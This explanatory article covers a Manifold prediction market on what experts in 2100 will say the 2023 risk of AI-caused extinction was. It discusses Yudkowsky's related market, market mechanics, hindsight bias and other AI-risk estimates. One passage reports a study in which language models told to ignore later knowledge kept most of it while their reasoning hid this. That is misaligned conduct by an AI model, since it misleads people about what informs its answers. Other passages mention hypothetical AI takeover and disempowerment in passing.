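# The Manifold market on what experts in 2100 will say the risk from AI was in 2023

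## The question, its author and Yudkowsky's connection to it

Isaac King created *If humanity survives to 2100*, a play-money prediction market on the betting site Manifold. If humanity is still around in 2100, King plans to ask experts what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI smarter than humans causing human extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. Traders bet on what the experts will answer, and the price has stood at 38%.

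King created this market, not Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky copied a different King market, about why humanity might survive AI, and gave the copy his own list of answers. Hundreds of people have traded in Yudkowsky's version, compared with 17 in King's market about 2100. The two are easy to confuse because traders in both imagine looking back on AI from a future that did not end badly.

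### How bets become a forecast

In a prediction market, people trade shares whose payout depends on a later event or verdict. Manifold's *FAQ* uses the example of a question on whether the Democrats would win the 2024 US presidential election. A YES share pays 1 if they win and nothing if they lose. If the share costs 0.50, a trader who puts the chance at 60% expects it to pay 0.60 on average, a profit of 0.10. With a belief *p* and a price *c*, the expected profit on a YES share is *p* − *c*. A NO share costs 1 − *c* and pays 1 if the event does not happen, so its expected profit is *c* − *p*. Anyone who disagrees with the price therefore has a reason to trade, and each trade pushes the price towards that person's belief. A price of 0.38 can then serve as a forecast of 38%.

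The case for trusting such a number depends on traders wanting to make money. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* argues that either a market does at least as well as the best expert over the long run, or there is a way to get rich quickly. If the election forecaster Nate Silver consistently beat the market, a trader could profit by always betting on his forecasts, and those bets would move the price to match them. The argument only works if traders can collect their winnings and care about them.

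Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. Its users trade in a play currency called mana, written Ṁ, and each correct share pays Ṁ1. New users get Ṁ1,000 free and can buy more, but nobody can turn mana back into cash. *Play Money And Reputation Systems*, also on Astral Codex Ten, argues that people value play money because a large balance shows that its owner is a good forecaster. A rich but unskilled user could undermine this by buying a large balance, so Manifold attaches prestige to trading profits.

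Any Manifold user can open a market on any subject, and its creator normally decides how it is settled. Creators may use their own judgement and, if they have good reason, may settle a yes-or-no question at a percentage between the two. Someone can therefore run a market on a matter of opinion, or on a number that a group will name decades from now. An automated market maker, a program that adjusts the price after each trade, quotes a price even when hardly anyone is trading.

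### A verdict in place of an outcome

A market on whether humanity will die out by some date is the obvious way to bet on AI risk, but it can reward only traders who buy NO. If humanity does die out, nobody will be left to settle the market or spend the winnings.

Forecasters noticed this on other sites too. On Metaculus, where users compete for points, one user said the best strategy for a question about extinction by 2100 was to enter the lowest possible probability. If humanity survives, that answer earns the most points, and if it does not, no one will be interested in the score. The user called this advice "pseudo humorous". A commenter who repeated it on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* suspected that a fair number of forecasters took such reasoning seriously, or were careless about these distant questions for other reasons.

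King's question avoids the problem of settling a bet on extinction, because survivors can find out what experts in 2100 think the risk from AI was in 2023 and pay each other accordingly. Someone who believes the risk was 60%, and that later experts will agree, can buy YES at 38% and profit even if nobody dies.

Another Manifold user created a market with the same design, *If humanity survives this century*, which attracted three traders. A panel of experts in 2100 is to estimate humanity's chance of survival as it stood on 1 January 2024. The panel will answer with a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over all the probabilities between 0 and 1, because a single figure would not show how unsure the experts are. The creator calls the market a "proof of concept" for avoiding perverse incentives in questions about existential risk, but acknowledges that people already have a strong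 incentive to be accurate when accuracy might help save everyone.

King is a heavy user of Manifold who built a search tool for it and has written several essays on forecasting. On a profile at the funding site Manifund, King claims "first place on the inverse Manifold profit leaderboard", meaning the largest losses. King's essay *Understanding subjective probabilities* is relevant to the market because asking for the "correct" level of risk assumes that a probability can be correct. The essay argues that a probability describes what the speaker knows, not a property of the thing itself. On this view, the 50% chance of heads is not a property of the coin, since the same flip repeated exactly would land the same way every time. Calling heads 50% likely means that the speaker has no reason to expect one result over the other.

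A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that ignorance cannot be the whole meaning. In the reader's example, someone rolls a die and counts a six as tails. On any other roll, they flip a coin weighted to land heads three times in five. The chance of heads is 5/6 × 3/5 = 1/2, and calculating it takes a good deal of information. King replied that the person still lacks whatever information would distinguish heads from tails.

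King's explanation of probability ranges in the essay is more useful for AI risk. When people give a range, such as 20% to 50%, King takes them to mean that an ideal reasoner with the same information would probably settle somewhere inside it. By that standard, the correct estimate for 2023 would be the one such a reasoner would have drawn from that year's evidence, even if the catastrophe never came. King did not write this standard into the market, so the experts of 2100 may use another.

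### Yudkowsky's market on why things went well

Yudkowsky's market is titled "If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?" Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. On the market's Manifold page, Yudkowsky describes it as a duplicate, "with different options", of a King market about the reason for humanity's survival. A commenter on Manifold quotes the King market's rule, under which King will pick the answer closest to "why we didn't all die", or a mix of answers if several reasons mattered.

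Yudkowsky replaced survival with a stricter standard, an "okay" outcome. Existing humans must not suffer death or any other awful fate, and the future must reach at least 20% of the value that the best possible arrival of superhuman AI could have produced. Yudkowsky's best case is an AI that correctly carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", his term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. The value is "cosmopolitan", so it is not confined to the interests of one group or species.

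Readers argued about the 20% threshold after *Manifold If okay AGI why*, a link post on LessWrong, announced the market as "arguably the most important topic" any prediction market had yet covered. One reader asked why 20% should be okay and 0.00002% not, since an AI might keep nearly the whole galaxy and leave humanity a small share that could still feel wonderful to the people living on it. Another replied that the two figures differ by a factor of a million, and that both seem infinite only because we are so far from either. The small share is close to a total loss if value grows in proportion to resources, but close to a total success if the first small share matters far more than all the rest. One reader thought it disingenuous to warn of bad outcomes while counting hundreds of galaxies full of humans as one. A reply defending the threshold conceded that it was "arbitrary and personal".

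Yudkowsky wrote fifteen stories, lettered A to O, about how an okay outcome might happen. In several, alignment, or getting an AI to want what its makers intend, turns out to be manageable. Training a model on human data and rewarding it for being kind works (J), aligning systems built by familiar methods is easier than Yudkowsky expects (C), AI improves slowly enough for people to learn from each stage before the next (I), or earlier AIs do the alignment research (M). Others depend on people acting well: a worldwide agreement holds back powerful AGI until humans have enhanced themselves (A), an enormous effort buys enough time (B), a crash project succeeds (N), someone finds a type of AI that is much easier to align (K), or early AI makes civilisation saner (O).

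The remaining scenarios are stranger. AGIs that cannot align their own successors work honestly with humans on the problem (D). An AI with odd motives happens to fill the universe with cheerful life and spares the people already alive (E). A very clever trick gets good behaviour out of an AI that nobody could otherwise align (F). It is impossible to build anything clever enough to do without human cooperation (G). Many rival AGIs hold one another in check, and humanity keeps a share (H). Civilisation collapses first and a wiser one replaces it (L). L is the only scenario that counts as okay even if many people now alive die. Another answer covers "something wonderful" that matches none of the lettered scenarios.

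Yudkowsky warned readers of the list that people assign more total probability to an outcome when someone splits it into many named versions and leaves the alternative whole. To take invented numbers, a reader who would have put the chance of an okay outcome at 10% might look at fifteen stories, give each about 4%, and arrive at 60%. Yudkowsky calls this the counterpart of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which someone splits an event into many supposedly necessary steps and multiplies their probabilities. Ten steps at 70% each give under 3%, however likely the event actually is. One trader replied that there really are that many good outcomes, and more.

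The prices cannot settle that disagreement, because they divide 100% among the reasons on the assumption that the outcome is okay. A price of 19% on story J is therefore compatible with any view of how likely an okay outcome is. A commenter on *Manifold If okay AGI why*, who signs as Jennifer, sorted the stories by what they require of people. Leaving aside the catch-all answer, she found 74% of the probability on stories that rely mostly on luck. She also pointed out that a good outcome of any kind might still be very unlikely.

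A copy of the Manifold page saved in March 2026 shows 559 traders, with J at 17%, C at 15% and M at 13%. It probably shows an older state of the market, since a copy from November 2025 already has 582 traders. The highest count is 593, in a copy from February 2026, with about Ṁ370,000 traded. The prices of some of the answers are listed below in order of the number of traders.

| Answer | 559 traders (saved March 2026) | 582 traders (November 2025) | 585 traders (December 2025) | 593 traders (February 2026) |
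|---|---|---|---|---|
| J: kind training just works | 17% | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| C: alignment easier than expected | 15% | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| M: AIs do the alignment research | 13% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| I: slow, gradual progress | 8% | 7% | 5% | 18% |
| D: AGIs cooperate on alignment | 1.2% | 11% | 1% | 1.3% |
| E: odd motives, happy result | 3% | 1.5% | 33% | 1.3% |
| Something wonderful, not listed | 8% | 9% | 8% | 16% |

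J hardly moves, but E goes from 1.5% in Manifold's November copy to 33% in the December one, and is back at 1.3% by February. News about AI seems unlikely to have caused that swing, and traders' comments suggest other explanations. One found that Ṁ3 would lift an answer from 0% to 10%, and another called the market a "keynesian beauty contest", which players win by guessing what other players will favour. Answer K once reached 80%, which one trader attributed to the strong beliefs of a single user, Krantz. In a sister market that Yudkowsky opened for user-written answers, "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" was at one point in second place at 14%.

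Although the two markets are similar, traders in Yudkowsky's bet on what caused a good outcome, while traders in King's bet on how large the danger was, whatever the cause of the outcome. Every answer in Yudkowsky's market pays only if things went well, so the market doesn't measure the size of the danger. Humanity might survive because AI was never very dangerous, or because people saw a grave danger and worked hard to avert it. These are competing answers in Yudkowsky's market, but in King's the first could lead to a low number and the second to a high one.

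The two creators also draw the line between good and bad outcomes in different places. A future in which humans live comfortably on a sliver of the galaxy while AIs hold the rest would fall short of Yudkowsky's "okay", but under King's statement it would be a catastrophe only if the humans considered their condition worse than extinction. King also sets a deadline of 2075 for the catastrophe, twenty-five years before the poll. Yudkowsky's market runs to 2200 and sets no date by which the danger counts as past. One trader predicted that people would wrongly conclude that "the threat was overblown" and start arguing over the winning answer before any AI had posed the real test.

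## How the market is to be resolved in 2100

According to the market's Manifold page, in 2100 King will poll philosophers, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests), AI professionals, superintelligences and "whatever other entities could reasonably be called 'experts'". King will ask them what probability it was correct to assign in 2023 to King's statement that AI would bring extinction or worse before 2075, although by 2100 everyone will know whether it did.

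King adds that "humanity" includes any non-biological successors that biological humans "voluntarily turned into". If everyone alive in 2060 chose to copy their minds into computers and give up their bodies, humanity would count as having survived. If an AI forced the change on them, the statement would have come true. King doesn't say how to treat cases in between, such as an AI persuading everyone to make the change.

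### From a poll to a payout

King never explicitly says that the market will resolve to the poll's figure, but it is hard to see how else it could resolve, since the title refers to a "level" of risk. Manifold wants creators to have a good reason for resolving to a percentage, and King has one because the answer to the question is a percentage.

Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, an older help page, explains that if a creator settles a market at 30%, 100 YES shares pay Ṁ30 and 100 NO shares pay Ṁ70. At 38%, 100 YES shares in King's market cost Ṁ38, before fees and the price increase that the purchase itself causes. If the poll result is 20%, the shares pay Ṁ20 and the buyer loses Ṁ18. If it is 60%, they pay Ṁ60 and the buyer gains Ṁ22. Someone who bought 100 NO shares for Ṁ62 would gain Ṁ18 in the first case and lose Ṁ22 in the second.

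A YES share pays *r*, the poll result, so a trader who buys one at price *c* makes a profit of *r* − *c*. The price is therefore closer to the traders' average guess at *r* than to the chance of an event. A trader who is sure the experts will say 38% should value a share at Ṁ0.38, and so should a trader who thinks the experts are equally likely to say 6% or 70%.

### What King leaves open

King doesn't say whether the market should resolve to the mean or the median of the experts' answers, and the choice could change the result a lot. If six experts in ten say 2% and the other four say 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is 33%. Our buyer of 100 YES shares would lose Ṁ36 if the market used the median and Ṁ5 if it used the mean.

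The choice of experts is just as open. King names several groups but sets no quotas, so a poll of a thousand AI professionals and ten philosophers would fit the description, as would the reverse. Superintelligences make the choice harder, because someone could run a million copies of the same AI. King doesn't say whether those copies would get a million votes or one, whether an AI that knows far more than any human should count for more, or whether an AI is a suitable judge of how dangerous AI was.

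King also doesn't say how the market should resolve if people are alive in 2100 but living through a fate worse than extinction. The title requires only that humanity survive, so the poll could go ahead if anybody were able and willing to run it. The experts would presumably give the statement a high probability, since it would have come true. The market could then settle on their answer or resolve N/A, which cancels a market and returns the stakes.

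The poll takes place twenty-five years after the 2075 deadline, which gives the experts time to find out how close a disaster came, or whether an apparent escape was real. But if AI wiped out humanity in 2080, the statement would still be false and there would be no experts left to poll. An expert in 2100 who thinks AI was bound to kill everyone eventually, though probably not before 2075, should still give a low probability.

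King may well not live to run the poll. Martin Randall, another Manifold user, asked how the market should resolve in that case. King replied that whoever is in charge should run "the same experiment", as close as possible to how King would have done it, and resolve the market on the results. King named no successor. Manifold's current rules let moderators step in under exceptional circumstances, and only moderators or staff can cancel a market. The older guide let creators cancel their own markets, and an older Manifold FAQ gave "Nothing" as the answer to what happens if a creator never resolves a market. Manifold would have to last until 2100 for any version of these rules to apply.

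### Two meanings of "correct"

Suppose that in 2023 someone is about to roll a die, and a six will kill everyone. The die looks ordinary, and nobody can examine it. It lands on three. Years later, investigators cut it open and find a weight that gave it a 60% chance of landing on six.

The evidence available in 2023 supported a probability of one in six, or about 17%. Neither the good result nor the hidden weight changes this evidence-based probability. The underlying risk, given how the die was actually weighted, was 60%. A trader who bought 100 YES shares at 38% loses Ṁ21 if the experts of 2100 take "correct" to mean the evidence-based probability, and gains Ṁ22 if they take it to mean the underlying risk. The underlying risk could also have been lower than the evidence-based probability, since the weight might have made a six almost impossible.

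King's essay on subjective probability favours the evidence-based reading, because it treats a probability as describing what someone knows. The poll's wording also fits that reading, since the question is what probability was correct to assign "in 2023". But an expert who has spent a career learning how AI works may find it strange to call 17% correct when everyone now knows about the weight.

The die example also makes the underlying risk look easier to define than it is. A judge who knew the exact force and angle of the throw would have put the chance of a six at zero. To get 60%, the judge has to know how the die was weighted but not how it was thrown. With AI, someone would have to decide which facts count as part of the die, such as how hard it was to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intended, and which count as part of the throw, such as whether a particular engineer noticed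 a fault in time. King's instructions give no guidance on this.

The experts also can't check their answer against what happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, pointed out that nobody can refute a claim that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s was zero, or 7%, or 98.6%. We can rule out only 100%, because the war didn't happen.

### Whether survivors can judge the risk

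In the comments on Manifold, Camille Perrin predicts that "the hindsight bias will be enormous". Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge what happened as having been more likely than it seemed beforehand. Here it would lead the experts to think that survival had always been likely, and so to underestimate the risk.

Perrin adds that the poll can take place only in a world without doom. If AGI always leads to doom, that world has no AGI, so there will be no superintelligence to answer the poll, "only lowly biased human". When another user asked what that phrase meant, Perrin replied that humans are not very good reasoners compared to the ideal.

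The inference is valid, but the premise is very strong. Even if AGI killed everyone in 90% of cases, survivors in the other 10% could live alongside AGIs and poll them too. Another commenter made a similar reply, doubting that people widely accept that a non-genocidal AI is impossible.

Perrin's premise could be right without the correct answer being low. If AGI is certain to be fatal, the risk in King's statement is roughly the chance that somebody builds it in time to kill everyone before 2075. The humans answering the poll would have to estimate that chance knowing that nobody did. They might conclude that AGI had been out of reach, which would suggest a low risk, or that governments had stopped it weeks before it would have been built, which would suggest a high one.

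Fischhoff's experiments give some idea of how far knowing the result might move the experts in 2100. In the first, students in Israel read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave probabilities to four possible endings. Some students also read a sentence presenting one of the endings as true. Fischhoff varied which ending, so most of these students read a false one. Students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who read an ending gave it a higher probability than students who read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

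The second experiment is closer to King's poll. Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The reported ending still gained 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students tried to guess how other students who had not known the ending answered, and the gain was 8.7 points.

A nine-point shift in King's poll would turn an answer of 38% into 29%. Fischhoff also found that hearing an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and doubling the odds of survival would turn 38% into about 23%. Shifts of this size would matter a good deal to a trader, although "enormous" seems too strong. But the effect was larger for endings that had seemed unlikely, so experts who would otherwise have thought survival unlikely might shift further.

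Some of the shift could also be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkas won. If the judge hears that they won a fifth, the judge's estimate of their chance of winning such a war should rise above 50%. Similarly, an expert should take humanity's survival into account when estimating the underlying risk from AI, though survivors see only the futures in which humanity survived. The expert should ignore that survival when estimating how much risk the evidence of 2023 supported.

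Later research has mostly found a weaker effect than Fischhoff did. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined the existing studies and found a correlation of 0.17, so knowing the outcome explained about 3% of the variation in people's judgements. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical distance between a person's answer and the average.

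Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a shift of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a shift of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. Pinto (2024) reported the other failure in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two may not be independent. On this evidence the bias is probably real and moderate. But the laboratory studies mostly concern matters in which the participants have no stake, and it is hard to know how well the results apply to people judging a danger that could have prevented their own existence.

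Memory won't help much either. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When they later recalled their estimates, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had occurred. Few of the experts will remember the period, since a person who was 20 in 2023 will be 97 in 2100. Forecasts written down in 2023 would be a better guide.

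Today's AI models have a version of this problem, so superintelligent respondents may have it too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine language models questions from forecasting contests and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models did much better on questions whose answers were already in their training data, and telling them to ignore that data removed only 48% of the advantage. Models trained to reason at length kept more of the advantage than the others. Their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned anything from after the cut-off, so a model can appear to have set aside what it knows when it hasn't.

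It may work better to withhold knowledge of later events. In *Hindcast* (2026), an AI forecaster searches only Reddit posts written before a chosen date, and researchers compare its forecast with the market price on that date. The experts of 2100 could go further and train an AI only on text written by the end of 2023, then ask it for the risk. Its answer would estimate the evidence-based probability but would be little help in measuring the underlying risk.

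### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The commenter who replied to Perrin also argued that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis "without enormous hindsight bias". In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island, and for thirteen days it was close to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Like the experts in King's poll, anyone estimating that risk today knows that the worst did not happen.

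President Kennedy thought the chance of war was "between 1 in 3 and even", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*. Nye (2012), in *The Cuban missile crisis at 50*, describes a 1987 meeting at Harvard of Kennedy's surviving advisers, who had put the risk lower. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, recalled thinking at the time that the probability of nuclear war might be one in 50. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said it had been about zero. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the odds were around 1%.

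McNamara rated the risk much higher after learning in the 1990s that the Soviets had already delivered nuclear weapons to Cuba. The local Soviet commander had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons and could have launched them without further codes or orders from Moscow. In 2002, it emerged that two Soviet submarines forced to the surface by American destroyers had each carried a nuclear torpedo, and that their captains had considered using them. The engineer Martin Hellman cites discoveries like these in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* as reasons to discount the optimism of Bundy and Dillon. He puts the chance of such a crisis leading to the use of nuclear weapons at 10% to 50%.

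The commenter has a point. McNamara raised his estimate despite decades of peace, while hindsight bias alone would have lowered it. But nobody knows what the risk really was, so we can't measure how biased any of these figures are. Dillon gave his estimate a quarter of a century after the crisis ended safely, and hindsight may have influenced it.

The new evidence also bears mainly on the underlying risk. Kennedy and his advisers did not know about the torpedoes, so one in 50 could have been a fair estimate given what they knew, even if the actual danger was much higher. If newly discovered records showed that an AI had nearly escaped control in the 2030s, experts in 2100 would likewise have to choose whether to judge the 2023 risk by what people knew then or by all the evidence since.

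The participants did not come to agree, either. The figures from Kennedy, McNamara, Bundy and Dillon have a mean of 11% and a median of 1.5%, if we take the middle of Kennedy's range and treat all four as answers to a single question. Treating them that way is a little unfair, since Kennedy was talking about war and McNamara about nuclear war, but respondents to King's poll may also have slightly different disasters in mind.

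Whether people see a near miss depends partly on how they explain the past. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017) reports that professional observers of world politics were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way if they were strongly committed to a general law of how events unfold and liked settled explanations. Someone convinced that nuclear deterrence works, for example, may see the peaceful end of the missile crisis as inevitable. By 2100, AI experts will have had decades to develop theories of why humanity survived. Those most attached to a theory on which AI was bound to turn out well may find it hard to believe that the risk was ever as high as 38%.

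## The price and what it can tell

The price of 38% comes from a copy of King's Manifold page saved on 13 September 2025. By then 17 people had traded a total of Ṁ388, an average of about Ṁ23 each. No other dated price has turned up, so 38% might have been a high point, a low point or the usual level. A complete record should exist, because *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of Manifold bets on personal goals, reports that Manifold time-stamps every order and makes it available through its public interface. A single price is less informative if one trader could easily have moved it.

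### How a trade moves the price

A trader on Manifold buys from an automated market maker, which holds a pool of YES and NO shares, unless another user has posted a suitable offer. When someone bets Ṁ1 on YES, the market maker adds one YES share and one NO share to the pool, since the pair always pays Ṁ1. It then gives the trader enough YES shares to bring the number of YES shares times the number of NO shares in the pool back to what it was before the bet. If the pool holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, the price of YES is *n*/(*n* + *y*), which rises as YES shares leave the pool.

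The code library *prediction_market* includes a small example from Manifold's documentation. A pool starts with 3 YES shares and 2 NO shares, so the product is 6 and the price is 40%. A bet of Ṁ1 on YES brings the pool to 4 YES and 3 NO. The trader then receives 2 YES shares, which leaves 2 YES and 3 NO and restores the product to 6. The Ṁ1 bet has raised the price by 20 points, to 60%.

For an example closer to King's market, suppose the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool multiply to 1,000,000. At a price of 38%, the pool holds about 1,277 YES shares and 783 NO shares. A trader who spends Ṁ217 on YES, ignoring fees, leaves 1,000 of each in the pool and moves the price to 50%. The trader gets about 494 shares at an average of Ṁ0.44, because the price rises during the purchase. A new user could make this trade with the free Ṁ1,000 and have most of it left.

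Manifold's actual rule is slightly more general than the one in the illustration. It keeps *y*^*p* × *n*^(1−*p*) constant, where *p* depends on the market's opening price (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*). Manifold's older guide describes the same rule in words. The two rules are identical for a market that opened at 50%. If King's market had opened at 38% with 1,000 shares on each side, moving it to 50% would cost about Ṁ204, so the difference is small.

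The size of King's pool matters more. The saved page shows "1k" beside the trading total, which probably means the pool contained about Ṁ1,000. If so, and if the market opened at 50%, traders could have spent the entire Ṁ388 on NO and lowered the price only to 34%. The price of 38% may therefore depend a good deal on where the market started. Some traders might have thought 10% was right but not cared enough to spend the mana needed to move the price there.

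Prices are harder to move in markets with more traders. According to Manifold's undated help page *Does a market’s liquidity increase as more people trade?*, the company adds Ṁ20 to the pool for each new trader, up to 100 traders. Under that rule, it would have added Ṁ340 for 17 traders, compared with the maximum of Ṁ2,000 for 100 or more.

### How long a stray trade lasts

A mistaken trade matters less if somebody soon reverses it. Rasooly and Rozzi tested how well traders on Manifold correct such mistakes, using 817 markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly chose whether to bet a market's price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5 or leave it alone. The average gap between the raised and lowered prices therefore started at about 10 points. It was 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after thirty days. After sixty days, it was 5.9 points in the markets that had not yet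 resolved.

Prices recovered more slowly in markets with fewer traders, reversing 17% of the push in a week where the number of traders was below the median, compared with 33% in the other markets. Where the question also appeared on Metaculus, prices reversed 47% of the push, compared with 23% elsewhere, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that traders with no outside estimate may treat the market's own price as evidence. In their simulations, a pushed price never recovers if traders adopt it as their belief.

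King's market would probably recover more slowly than most of the markets in the experiment. Those had an average of 27 traders and Ṁ1,879 in trades, and traders have no obvious outside estimate of what experts will say in 2100. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets due to resolve after 2025 because very long markets are less typical of other platforms, though they acknowledged that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026), which treats Manifold trades as reports of what people believe, excludes markets with fewer than 30 bettors.

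Manifold's general accuracy is some reason to take its prices seriously. Rasooly and Rozzi report that about 40% of its markets priced near 40% have resolved YES. But that record covers only resolved markets, and Manifold has existed only since 2021. The record therefore gives little information about a market that will resolve according to a poll in another 75 years.

### The cost of waiting until 2100

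A trader who spots a wrong price may not find it worth correcting. Maresca (2026) points out in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that a $0.50 share worth $0.60 on average brings the same profit whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the money could earn more in a safe bond.

In King's market the wait is about fifteen times as long. Suppose a trader knows that the poll will come out at 50% and buys the 494 YES shares in the illustration for Ṁ217. In 2100 the shares pay Ṁ247, for a profit of Ṁ30, or 14%, which comes to 0.17% a year.

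Even traders with extreme beliefs can't expect a much better return for waiting. A share pays at most Ṁ1, so a YES share bought at Ṁ0.38 can return at most about 1.3% a year, and a NO share bought at Ṁ0.62 at most about 0.6%. Traders earn those returns only if the experts answer 100% or 0%, respectively. A trader who correctly expects an answer of 10% earns about 0.5% a year on NO.

Traders do turn down returns like these. Bayesian Investor's *Manifold Markets* (2024), a blog post by a regular user, discusses a market on whether medicine would master head transplants within ten years. At a price of 7%, betting NO looked like "a nearly guaranteed win", but it required Ṁ93 for every 100 shares and might have earned less than 1% a year, which was unattractive compared with shorter markets.

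The same thing happens with real money on the betting site Polymarket, where shares that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 traded at around $0.96 for months. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) argue that buyers can be nearly certain of the outcome and still pay only that much, because they want compensation for having their money locked up. They model a price as the expected payout multiplied by a discount factor, which shrinks as the wait gets longer.

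At a discount rate of 4% a year, Ṁ1 due in 75 years is worth about Ṁ0.05 today. A trader who discounted mana at that rate and planned to hold until 2100 would pay at most Ṁ0.05 for a YES or NO share. The two prices add up to Ṁ1, so both shares would cost too much whenever the market was between 5% and 95%. At 38%, this trader would buy neither, even if convinced that 38% was badly wrong.

That rate is only an illustration, since mana can't be invested in bonds. A Manifold trader has to compare King's market with other markets on the site, and some people will bet for fun or to register an opinion. Manifold's loans also free up part of the mana. Traders can sell before 2100, but then they are betting on what later traders will pay, and selling a large holding in such a thin market lowers the price they get.

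Long waits may also pull prices towards 50%. Maresca describes a model by Antweiler (2012) in which this happens because the two sides tie up different amounts of money. At 38%, a buyer of YES commits Ṁ0.38 a share and a buyer of NO commits Ṁ0.62. The expected return on YES is 26% if the price is ten points too low, while the expected return on NO is only 16% if the price is ten points too high. Traders therefore have more reason to correct a price that is too low, so in this model King's price is more likely to be too high than too low.

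The size of the distortion is hard to estimate. Maresca cites Page and Clemen's (2013) analysis of 1,787 real markets, which found distortions of 4.7 to 10.9 points. Maresca's own experiment, which used AI language models as traders, found a distortion of only 0.72 points when the wait was two years instead of four days. Participation changed much more. The simulated traders put 75% of their wealth into the short markets and 17% into the long ones. If people respond the same way, the main effect of King's closing date is probably to keep them out of the market.

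The payout rule also discourages traders, since a YES share pays only the percentage that the poll produces. Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI*, a market on the result of a survey, works similarly and had attracted 14 traders by February 2026. One commenter there thought that the realistic answers ranged from 5% to 35%, so "your max win is pretty small" for the mana involved.

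### Other estimates of the danger

Larger groups have given lower figures for extinction itself. *Markets by James Dillard* listed the Manifold market "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" at 14%, with 814 traders, in June 2026. On Metaculus, a question by the user lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, stood at 2% in October 2025.

People who work on AI safety tend to give higher figures, at least when the question covers more than extinction. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the field gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ran from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. The organisers invited people concerned with existential risk, so the group is not a sample of AI experts in general.

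A broader panel of AI experts answered a different question between 19 May and 10 June 2026, estimating the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress was slow up to 2030 and 10% if it was rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Source | Question | Date | Respondents | Estimate |
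|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's market | What experts in 2100 will call the correct 2023 probability of AI causing extinction or worse before 2075 | September 2025 | 17 traders | 38% |
| Dillard | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | June 2026 | 814 traders | 14% |
| lbiii | AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | October 2025 | 76 forecasters | 2% |
| Survey of AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | 25% (median) |
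| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | May–June 2026 | AI experts | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |

The best-known figures from before 2023 come from a forecasting tournament that the same institute held in 2022. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction, or cut the population below 5,000, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These figures are too old to show what either group thinks now, but experts in 2100 could use them as part of the evidence for what people believed shortly before 2023.

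Like King's market, the tournament also rewarded people for predicting other people's views. Nobody could wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, so the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks themselves. Among AI experts in the top fifth, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, though there were only five of them. King's traders have a harder task, because they must predict the views of people who will know what happened.

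These numbers are for such different events that ranking them all from optimistic to pessimistic would be a mistake. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Someone can expect such an event and still think extinction very unlikely. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad enough to count under King's statement.

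Even figures from the same site may be inconsistent. When Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the population below 5,000, a question by jzima (2017) on human extinction by 2100 from any cause stood at 1%. The possibility of a few thousand survivors could in principle explain the difference, but different people may simply have answered the two questions.

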